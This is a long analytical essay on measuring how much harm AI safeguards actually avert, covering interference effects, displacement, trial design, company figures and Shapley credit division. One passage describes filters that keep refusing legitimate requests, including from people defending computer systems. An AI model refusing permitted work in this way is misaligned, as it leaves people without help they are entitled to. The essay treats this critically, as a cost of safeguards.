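direct(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[Yᵢ(wᵢ = 1) − Yᵢ(wᵢ = 0)]

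indirect(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} E[Yⱼ(wᵢ = 1) − Yⱼ(wᵢ = 0)]

direct(π) + indirect(π) = dV/dπ,

where V(π) is the average outcome when everyone's chance of treatment is π. The reasoning behind the last line is short. Raising one person's chance by a small amount ε means that this person gets the safeguard in an extra share ε of possible lotteries. Each time, that person's outcome changes by the direct effect and other people's outcomes change by the indirect one. Doing this for all n people and adding up the changes gives the effect of raising everyone's chance by ε.

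The result is a slope, the extra harm averted by a small rise in coverage, whereas total averted harm is the harm averted by the whole rise from zero coverage. In the invented town of 10,000, with risk to the unvaccinated falling in a straight line, one more dose at 70% coverage averts about 0.21 deaths. Multiplying the unrounded figure by the 7,000 doses gives 1,440 deaths, but the programme averted 2,560, because earlier doses each averted more deaths. To get the total, an analyst would need the slope at every coverage from zero to 70%. The slope can be zero when the total is large, as in a town where vaccination has already wiped out the disease.

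The slope can still help decide, for example, whether to extend a safeguard to slightly more users. But researchers can estimate it only if people differ in how much protection surrounds them. If 100 million users each have a 50% chance of getting the safeguard, the share who get it will fall between 49.99% and 50.01% in about 95 out of 100 lotteries. If everybody can affect everybody, researchers then have practically no differences in surrounding protection to compare. The trial can measure indirect effects only if researchers know who affects whom, because they can then compare people who happen to have many protected contacts with people who have few.

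*Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, by Vishesh Karwa, Edoardo Airoldi and Donald Rubin, explains why even this knowledge may not be enough for a count against zero coverage. In the paper, an *expected* effect averages over the mixtures of treated and untreated contacts that a policy produces, so an ordinary lottery at the policy's coverage provides the right data. An *average* effect compares two fixed conditions, such as treating a person and all their contacts versus treating none of them.

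A lottery seldom produces those fixed conditions. In a 50-50 lottery, someone with 20 relevant contacts has about a one in two million chance of being unprotected along with all 20 of them. Among 100 million users, that would be only about 48 people. If the harm affects one person in 100,000, the trial would almost certainly record no cases among them. The paper proves that, without further assumptions, the sample needed under such a lottery can grow exponentially with the number of contacts.

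It also proposes lotteries that use a map of contacts to put enough people in the conditions being studied, for example by choosing people who are far apart in the network. Assigning whole clusters of people together can also work if each person's contacts fall into few clusters. A chatbot company has no such map because it does not know which of its users might defraud which strangers. It could instead assume a formula for how risk changes with the number of protected contacts, but the estimate at zero coverage would then depend on that formula.

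### Launching region by region

A company that cannot withhold a safeguard for long could still randomise the order in which regions get it. The regions still waiting would show roughly how much harm occurs without the safeguard. Public health programmes are often phased in anyway. VanderWeele and colleagues note that Britain's meningococcal C campaign vaccinated adolescents first and finished by the end of 2000. But toddlers waiting for the vaccine lived among vaccinated teenagers, so their infection rates did not reflect zero coverage. Regions are a better unit than age groups if most of the harm stays within a region.

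In a regional launch, each person is protected at the same time as everyone else in the region. Comparing regions therefore captures the direct and indirect effects together, provided that neither crosses the border. Owusu and Avila Márquez treat this as a source of bias because they want the direct effect, but an analyst who wants the total would choose the design for this reason.

Suppose two regions have 1,000 frauds a year each. One gets a filter first, which cuts its frauds to 700. If some offenders turn to victims in the region still waiting for the filter, frauds there may rise to 1,100. Comparing the regions then gives an estimate of 400 averted frauds, but the filter averted only 200 across both. If the filter instead puts some international gangs out of business, frauds in the waiting region may fall to 900. The estimate is then 200, although the filter averted 400, so the same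 design can overstate or understate the total by a factor of two.

One precaution is to use regions that have little contact with each other, such as countries with different languages, though AI translation has lowered that barrier for fraudsters. Crépon and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. They reasoned that French job seekers rarely move for work, and they repeated the analysis without the region around Lille, where areas with and without the programme were adjacent, and the results held. Another precaution is to rely most on data from the first weeks, when few regions have the safeguard and those still waiting for it have had little time to change. That works for harms that respond quickly, such as scams, but would miss slow changes in teenagers' habits.

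### Sensitivity analysis and simulation

If researchers can't assign coverage at random, they can compare places where it differs for other reasons. VanderWeele and colleagues describe a study of 1,080 schools that differed in how many children they made repeat kindergarten. Repeating the year lowered a child's reading score by an estimated 8.2 points in schools that held few children back and 8.9 in schools that held many back. The study didn't randomize schools or children, so both estimates depend on the assumption that the researchers measured every difference that mattered. Comparing countries where age-checked chatbots are common with countries where they are rare would require the same assumption, which would be hard to believe because countries that insist on age checks probably protect teenagers in other ways too.

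Sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption must be before it overturns the conclusion. Owusu and Avila Márquez bound the possible bias by how strongly other people's treatment affects a person and how much the treatment of others differs between treated and untreated people. They then find the combinations of these two quantities at which an estimated benefit could be zero, which they call the breakdown frontier. A researcher who finds all those combinations implausible can keep the conclusion without knowing the exact bias.

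The breakdown point for total averted harm is simple to calculate. The total is zero when the rate without the safeguard equals today's average rate over everyone, which was 1.8 per 1,000 in the earlier example of a million people. To claim any benefit, a company would have to argue that the rate would have been higher than that without its safeguard. Rates from before the launch would help, but AI systems and their users change so quickly that last year's rate may be a poor guide.

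Simulation models try to calculate the missing rate. Epidemiologists can build on a well-understood process, because each infection comes from an earlier one. There is no equally reliable equation for how fraudsters respond to a filter. A minimal model might be

averted = F × c × b × (1 − m × s),

where F is the number of frauds without the filter, c the share committed on filtered services, b the share of those that the filter blocks, m the share of blocked offenders who try an unfiltered service, and s their success rate there. With F = 1,000, c = 60% and b = 50%, the filter blocks 300 frauds. If nobody moves, it averts all 300. If 80% move and 90% of those succeed, it averts 84.

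The company's records would show 300 blocked frauds in both cases. An ordinary trial could estimate b, but m and s have to come from elsewhere, such as police investigations or interviews with convicted fraudsters. Without that evidence, a simulation's results mostly reflect the analyst's guess about displacement. Simulations are more useful for deciding what to measure and for making predictions that a regional launch could test. For example, by analogy with the French queue, displacement should be greater where good unfiltered services are easy to find.

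### How many people would a trial need?

Suppose one person in 100,000 suffers a serious harm during the trial, and the safeguard lowers that risk by 20%. The usual formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²,

with p₀ = 1 in 100,000 and p₁ = 0.8 in 100,000. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The answer is about 35 million people per arm. They would produce only about 350 cases without the safeguard and 280 with it.

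That calculation treats people as independent, as in an ordinary trial of the direct effect. A trial of the total effect assigns whole regions, which differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguard. If their rates typically vary by 25% around the average, the trial would need about 55 regions of a million people in each arm. With regions of ten million, it would need about 24 per arm, or 240 million people. Even larger regions could not bring the number much below 20 per arm, because adding residents does not reduce the differences between regions. Adjusting for each region's rate before the launch would reduce the number needed, if those rates are stable.

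Indirect effects are probably smaller and therefore harder to detect. Detecting a 5% rise in the same harm among uncovered people would take about 640 million uncovered people in each arm, even before allowing for clustering. Together, the two arms would need more people than the 700 million weekly users that the *International AI Safety Report* counted across all leading AI systems in February 2026. A rise that small could still matter, because it could cancel a 20% fall among covered people if uncovered people far outnumber them.

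Researchers can reduce the number of people a study needs by choosing a more common outcome. For one that affects 1 person in 1,000, such as losing a small sum to a scam, about 350,000 people per arm would be enough to detect a 20% fall. But the safeguard may affect the common outcome differently from the serious one. For example, a filter might stop clumsy scams that cost people $50 but miss skilled ones that cost them their savings. Researchers can also follow people for longer. If the yearly rate of harm is constant, a five-year study needs about a fifth as many people as a one-year study, but few AI safeguards stay the same for that long.

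### Victims outside the service

A total has to include harm to people who never use the chatbot. The Kolkata trial could count cases among unvaccinated people because its staff carried out a census and set up five clinics where any resident with a fever could go, vaccinated or not. The French researchers had to survey people by internet, telephone and post because privacy rules kept them from linking the trial to tax or social security records, and they still could not find out what happened to ineligible job seekers. A chatbot trial would need data that cover users and non-users alike, perhaps hospital admissions for self-harm or fraud reports to banks, collected in the same way in every region.

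A trial that assigns a safeguard by the offender's region but counts harm by the victim's region can miss the safeguard's effect, even with complete records of victims. Suppose fraudsters in 20 equally large regions pick victims evenly from all 20, and a filter launched in ten regions halves the frauds committed from those ten. Total fraud falls by a quarter, but the drop is the same in every region, so comparing victims in regions with and without the filter would show no effect. Counting frauds by the offender's location would reveal the effect, but victims seldom know where the offender lives.

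### Is it ethical to withhold a safeguard?

A trial leaves some people without the safeguard. In the example with 35 million people per arm, a safeguard that worked as hoped would have prevented about 70 serious harms in the control group. If those harms were suicides, it is hard to imagine a company or an ethics board accepting them for a better estimate. The case for a trial is stronger when experts doubt that the safeguard helps, for instance because it may drive people to worse services or refuse help to those who defend others.

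Consent is also harder to obtain than in medicine. In Kolkata, everyone who took a vaccine gave written consent, and people in the control clusters got protection against hepatitis A. The people harmed in a chatbot trial might be strangers who never heard of it and got nothing in return. Randomizing the order of a launch is easier to defend, particularly if the company could not have launched everywhere at once. But companies usually can launch software everywhere at once, so any delay would be for the research.

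A company could run a trial without reducing anyone's protection by keeping its present safeguard in some regions and introducing a stricter one in others. The trial would measure the total effect of the change, including displacement. It would not measure how much harm the present safeguard already prevents, because no region would be without it.

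## How much prevented harm can one developer claim?

Most of the figures that AI companies publish about their safeguards count blocked attempts, closed accounts or better replies, not averted harm. Nobody knows how much harm would have followed without the safeguards. Even with perfect data, a developer whose safeguard overlaps with another could defend several different numbers. In an example below, two safeguards together avert 800 harms, and the developer of one could claim 300, 450 or 600.

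### What companies publish

OpenAI reports changes in how its models reply to people at risk of self-harm, most recently in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts the accounts it has closed in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) puts a dollar value on fraud attempts, and Google (2025) counts suspicious calls and messages. The robotaxi company Waymo estimated in September 2026 how many injuries its cars had prevented.

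| Company | Published figure | Type | What it would take to get averted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe replies in long test conversations about self-harm up 50% | Change in model behaviour | The failure rate in real use, and how much a bad reply raises the risk of self-harm |
| Anthropic | 11.4 million accounts banned, January to June 2026 | Blocked events | The number of people behind the accounts, and what they did before and after the ban |
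| Microsoft | $4 billion in fraud attempts stopped, April 2024 to April 2025 | Blocked events | The share that would have succeeded, and the share that succeeded elsewhere |
| Google | Over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month | Blocked events | The same, plus the share that really were malicious |
| Waymo | 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance | Direct count | The travel that would have happened without Waymo, and any effect on other road users |

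None of the five is a total count.

### Better replies about self-harm

OpenAI's 50% comes from internal tests that imitate high-risk conversations. A second test, in which the warning signs were spread over several conversations, showed a 39% improvement on the model that was ChatGPT's default in May 2026. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, and the share of failures removed depends on them. A 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, which removes one failure in eight, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three in four.

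An older figure is closer to real use. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that new safeguards and an updated model had cut the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65%. To turn this into averted harm, an analyst could calculate

averted = N × (f₀ − f₁) × d,

where N is the number of conversations with somebody at risk, f₀ and f₁ are the shares that got a bad reply before and after the change, and d is the extra chance that a bad reply leads to harm. The 65% is (f₀ − f₁)/f₀. With a million such conversations and an f₀ of 10%, there would be 65,000 fewer bad replies. If one bad reply in 10,000 leads to a suicide attempt that a good reply would have prevented, the change averted six or seven attempts. If it is one in 100, the change averted 650.

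OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which helps in estimating N. It publishes neither f₀ nor d, and d is much harder to determine because researchers would have to learn what happened to people after they closed the chat.

Even the 65% is less certain than it looks. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health topics agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The conversations are also so rare that software has trouble finding them. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught all of these messages and wrongly flagged just one in 1,000 of the others, about two-thirds of its flags would still be wrong.

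### Blocked attempts and closed accounts

According to a note at the end of Microsoft's publication, the $4 billion is the total of fraud and scam attempts against the company and its customers. Many of those attempts would have failed even without Microsoft's defences. If 1% of the money would have been lost without them, and fraudsters stole half that amount elsewhere instead, the averted loss is $20 million. If 20% would have been lost and fraudsters stole a tenth of that elsewhere, the averted loss is $720 million.

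Counts of attempts also grow when attackers keep trying. Microsoft blocked about 1.6 million automated sign-ups an hour, or about 14 billion a year. That is more than one for every person on Earth, so most must be repeated tries by the same programs.

A large total can also include mostly things other than the harm a reader has in mind. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, the company blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads worldwide in 2025, but only 602 million of them, about 7%, were related to scams.

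Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to the August 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January 2026 edition. The 11.4 million banned in early 2026 is almost eight times the number for the second half of 2025. This increase is not good evidence that Anthropic averted eight times as much harm, because Claude may have had more users, detection may have improved, and people may have opened new accounts after losing old ones.

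The stated grounds for a ban also widened after the August 2025 edition, which mentions only breaches of the usage policy. The two later editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on where Claude is available. Some of the 11.4 million may therefore have been banned only for signing up from a country where Claude is unavailable. Users appealed 398,000 bans and won 42,000 of the appeals, about one in ten.

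Reports on individual cases give more information about harm, but they cover few cases. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, a subset of all such bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an organisation's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Cancelling that key would stop the attacks only until the thieves found another, and each cancellation would add one to the count of blocked accounts.

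OpenAI's reports also describe stopping accounts without establishing how much harm that averted. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the company's ban on a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. The network may have been in contact with hundreds of targets, and OpenAI does not know how much they lost. The averted harm is what the scammers would have stolen after the ban if they had kept ChatGPT, minus what they stole without it. That difference could be small, because criminals can use other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models for different parts of an operation.

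Banned users may not need AI for much of their work either. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be the original work of local staff who did not know their real employer. They could keep writing after the ban.

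### Crashes avoided

Waymo's figure is the only one of the five that counts injuries. A robotaxi is not a safeguard on an AI system, but the calculation is the direct count from the vaccine studies with miles in place of people:

averted crashes = miles driven × (human crash rate − Waymo crash rate).

By the end of March 2026, Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas, so the formula gives about 706 averted crashes. Waymo's own figure is 707, presumably because it used unrounded rates. Three months later, the number of averted crashes had reached 841, out of roughly 1,026 crashes that human drivers would have had.

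The count depends on the human crash rate, which is an estimate. Waymo assumes that the police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes, and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the count would fall from 841 to about 510. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes and ordinary drivers often don't. In a comparison without this adjustment, Waymo's cars still had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The count also depends on location. The human rate is 7.25 in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix, so San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles to March 2026 but 62% of the averted crashes.

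Counting the total harm averted would require knowing what people would have done without Waymo. The formula assumes that human drivers would have covered the same distance. But some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If human drivers would have covered only four-fifths of that distance, the count falls from 841 to about 640. Other drivers may also drive more or less safely around robotaxis.

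Adding up averted crashes car by car can also count a prevented collision twice. The human benchmark is a rate of crashed *vehicles*, so a collision between two cars counts once for each. This has little effect now, because robotaxis are rare and hardly any collision involves two of them. If they replaced every car in a city, the sum would count each prevented two-car collision twice.

### Dividing credit between overlapping safeguards

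AI companies already have this problem. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp, and later shared its own signals with other companies. If the ban prevented 100 frauds, OpenAI and WhatsApp could each truthfully say that those frauds would have happened without its work, and a regulator who added up their claims would count 200 prevented frauds.

In an invented example, fraudsters would cheat 1,000 people a year without safeguards. Safeguard A alone would avert 600 of these frauds, safeguard B alone would avert 500, and both together avert 800. There are at least three ways to assign the credit.

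| Rule | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole effect: what the safeguard would avert if it were the only one | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Last addition: what it adds when the other is already there | 800 − 500 = 300 | 800 − 600 = 200 | 500 |
| Shapley value: the average of the two | 450 | 350 | 800 |

If each developer is credited with the frauds its safeguard would avert alone, the total exceeds the number of frauds that would have happened without any safeguards. If each is credited only with the frauds its safeguard averts when added to the other, 300 averted frauds are credited to neither developer, because either safeguard would have stopped them without the other.

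Neither safeguard has failed here. If A stops 600 of 1,000 frauds and B independently stops half of the remaining 400, together they stop 800. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, describe such layering as a common strategy among developers, known as defence-in-depth. One layer can catch what another misses, but their coverage will also overlap.

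The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the third rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine adding the safeguards one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each adds when its turn comes. A safeguard's Shapley value is its average over all the orders. For safeguard i out of n,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs through every set of the other safeguards, |S| is the number of safeguards in the set and v(S) is the harm that the set averts. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two safeguards there are only two orders, so A gets half of 600 plus half of 300.

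Shapley proved that no other rule meets all four of these conditions: the credits add up to the total, safeguards that always contribute equally get equal credit, a safeguard that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two separate harms can be added together.

The rule also settles the dispute over the invented town of 10,000, where personal protection averted 560 deaths if counted last and 1,680 if counted first. The Shapley value of personal protection is the average of the two, 1,120, and the fall in infection is credited with the other 1,440. Counting dose by dose gave the same split because the example assumed that infection falls in a straight line as coverage rises. With another curve, the two methods would usually differ.

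### What a Shapley value can't tell anyone

An even-handed division is useful for sharing out a bill or a reward, but it is a poor guide to decisions because the 450 it assigns to A is not the effect of either removing or introducing A. If the developer switches A off while B is still running, 300 more people will lose money. If a country with neither safeguard introduces A, 600 fewer people will lose money. A company that publishes the 450 figure should call it a share of the credit, or readers will take it for the effect of the safeguard.

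A Shapley value can also give credit to a safeguard that currently adds nothing. If B caught only frauds that A also catches, the two together would avert 600. B's last-addition credit would be zero, but its Shapley value would be 250. Some credit may be reasonable, since B would avert 500 frauds if A failed. But a company deciding whether to keep paying for B should estimate how likely A is to fail, which the Shapley value does not account for.

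Companies could also game the rule. Suppose A's developer lists an exact copy of A as a separate safeguard. The copy averts no additional harm, but B now comes first in a third of the orders instead of half, so its credit falls from 350 to 300. A and its copy get 250 each, for a total of 500 instead of 450. Somebody other than the developers would therefore have to decide what counts as one safeguard and whether banks and police belong on the list.

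Getting the data is a bigger obstacle. Ten safeguards can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the formula uses the harm averted by every combination. A company normally sees one combination at a time. It could test individual safeguards on recorded attacks, but recordings don't show how attackers would have changed their approach if a safeguard had been missing.

### Programmes that start at different times

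Public health has the same problem when several programmes target the same disease. A University of Washington dissertation, *Quantifying averted burden from infectious disease control policies* (2025), describes the Shapley value as the preferred way to divide averted harm among such programmes. It then introduces a version called sequential Shapley value estimation, for measures that begin at different times and have overlapping effects. It uses this version to estimate how many HIV infections and deaths each of three biomedical measures prevented among children under 15 in sub-Saharan Africa.

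Timing complicates how credit is divided, as a simple extension of the fraud example shows, though this is not the dissertation's algorithm. Safeguard A runs for two years, and B joins it for the second. A averts 600 frauds in the first year, and the two together avert 800 in the second, for a total of 1,400. If credit follows the order of arrival, A gets 1,200 and B gets 200. If the analyst calculates Shapley values for each year separately, A gets 600 + 450 = 1,050 and B gets 350.

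Crediting by arrival matches what each launch changed at the time, but it gives the first safeguard credit for the whole overlap, even if the later one would have done just as well alone. Splitting by year avoids this, and works as long as each year's harm depends only on the safeguards running that year. That condition fails for HIV, because preventing a child's infection one year prevents a possible AIDS death several years later, when other programmes may have started. It can also fail for misuse of AI. If a ban in January leads the police to a scam compound, the ban deserves part of the credit for the frauds this averts in June.

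The dissertation's work on malaria addresses a different question. It proposes judging outbreak detection methods by the burden they avert, and applies the idea to Uganda. The same standard would suit AI companies' threat reports. Detecting a scam network averts no harm until someone acts on the information, so its value depends on how fast and how well others respond.

### Two safeguards that need each other

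When safeguards overlap, the harm each would avert alone adds up to more than they avert together. The sum is too low when offenders can easily switch between services, as the evidence on displacement suggests they sometimes do. Suppose two chatbot services each have 500 fraudsters, who each commit one fraud if they can. A filter on either service blocks 450 of its fraudsters. If only one service has a filter, 350 of those 450 succeed on the other service, so the filter averts 100 frauds. If both have filters and nobody blocked by one can get past the other, the two filters avert 900 frauds, compared with the 200 we would get by adding their separate effects.

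| Rule | Credit for each filter | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Sole effect | 100 | 200 |
| Last addition | 900 − 100 = 800 | 1,600 |
| Shapley value | 450 | 900 |

In the first example, credit by last addition fell short of the total. Here it exceeds the total by 700. Each company can correctly say that removing its filter would bring back 800 frauds, but the two figures can't be added together because they count mostly the same frauds.

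The Shapley value of the first company's filter is 450, the same as safeguard A's. But A was useful alone and partly redundant when combined with other safeguards, whereas this filter is essential to the combination despite being nearly useless by itself. This is the difference a regulator most needs to know about, and neither a single number for credit nor the company's own records of blocked fraudsters would show it.

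The example also shows why neither company might go first. Suppose a filter costs $300,000 and each company values an averted fraud at $1,000. The first company to install a filter would get a benefit worth only $100,000, but once it has one, the second company's filter would add a benefit worth $800,000. Each company would willingly install a filter if it were sure the other would too, which is an argument for a joint commitment or a law. In a trial on one service, a single filter would avert only 100 frauds, and that result might persuade both companies to abandon the idea.

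A third service without a filter would reduce the number of frauds the two filters avert together. If seven in nine blocked fraudsters could still succeed there, that number would fall from 900 to 200. Open models may provide such an alternative. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from open models, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can restore it.

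For cyberattacks the gap may be shorter. Microsoft (2026), summarizing its latest *Digital Defense Report*, says open models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks. A filter on a leading closed model might therefore delay a given kind of attack by about seven months, or longer if attackers lack the hardware or skill to run an open model. This delay is still useful if defenders use it to repair their systems. But a company would overstate its filter's effect if it claimed to have averted such attacks for years.

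### Marginal risk

The same reasoning appears in debates about whether to release a model. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds, given what people can already get. If H(S) is the expected harm when the set of models S is available, the marginal risk of releasing model m is

H(S ∪ {m}) − H(S).

This is credit by last addition, applied to harm caused instead of harm averted. It differs from the measure in Anthropic's threat report, where "uplift" means how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. If an attack takes 100 hours without AI, 12 hours with an open model and 10 hours with a new closed model, the new model's uplift is 90 hours, but it saves only two hours compared with the open model.

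Marginal risk is the right quantity for predicting the effect of a single release, but problems arise when several companies rely on it at once.

In the last example, 100 frauds remain when both services have filters. There are 900 if one company removes its filter, and 1,000 if the other then does the same. The second company can correctly say that its decision added only 100 frauds. If the two act at the same time and each takes the other's decision as given, both can make that claim. Frauds have then risen by 900, but the companies' figures add up to only 200, leaving 700 that neither counts.

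### Clauses about what rivals do

At least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These documents set out the tests and safeguards a company intends to apply as its models become more capable. Several have contained a clause that makes the company's safeguards depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy states that the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passes a dangerous capability threshold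 without equivalent measures, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework states more generally that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Companies revise these documents often, so it is worth checking the version in force before relying on a clause.

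The case for such clauses is that a safeguard has drawbacks even when it has stopped working. Once offenders have moved to an unprotected model, a filter may do little except refuse legitimate requests, including those of people defending computer systems. A careful company that keeps burdensome restrictions may also lose customers to a careless one, and with them its influence over the industry. Including a clause is at least honest, because a company that promised never to change its safeguards might break the promise under pressure, without warning and without having to explain why.

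However, the clauses rely on marginal risk, so they can miss small increases that add up. One company after another could pass OpenAI's test of overall risk, each adding only a little, until the combined increase was large. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum level of protection, but that level depends on the least careful developer. If every developer had the same clause, the others could all lower their safeguards to just above that level.

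The company invoking the clause would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether offenders have switched, and no one has good data on the second point. It would have a commercial reason to conclude that both are true. Because open models are only months behind, it could often find some system to cite.

Some safeguards remain useful even after offenders have alternatives. OpenAI could pass on information about the Cambodian scammers because they were using its service and it was monitoring that use. If a company relaxes its refusals in response to a rival, it can still monitor misuse and warn others. A clause that treats all safeguards alike would allow it to drop the monitoring too.

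Before using such a clause, a company could publish two estimates: the harm its change would add given what rivals have already released, and the harm added if every developer with a similar clause did the same. For the two chatbot services, the first figure is 100 and the second is 900. Both estimates would be rough in practice, but a company that published only the first would leave out most of the harm.
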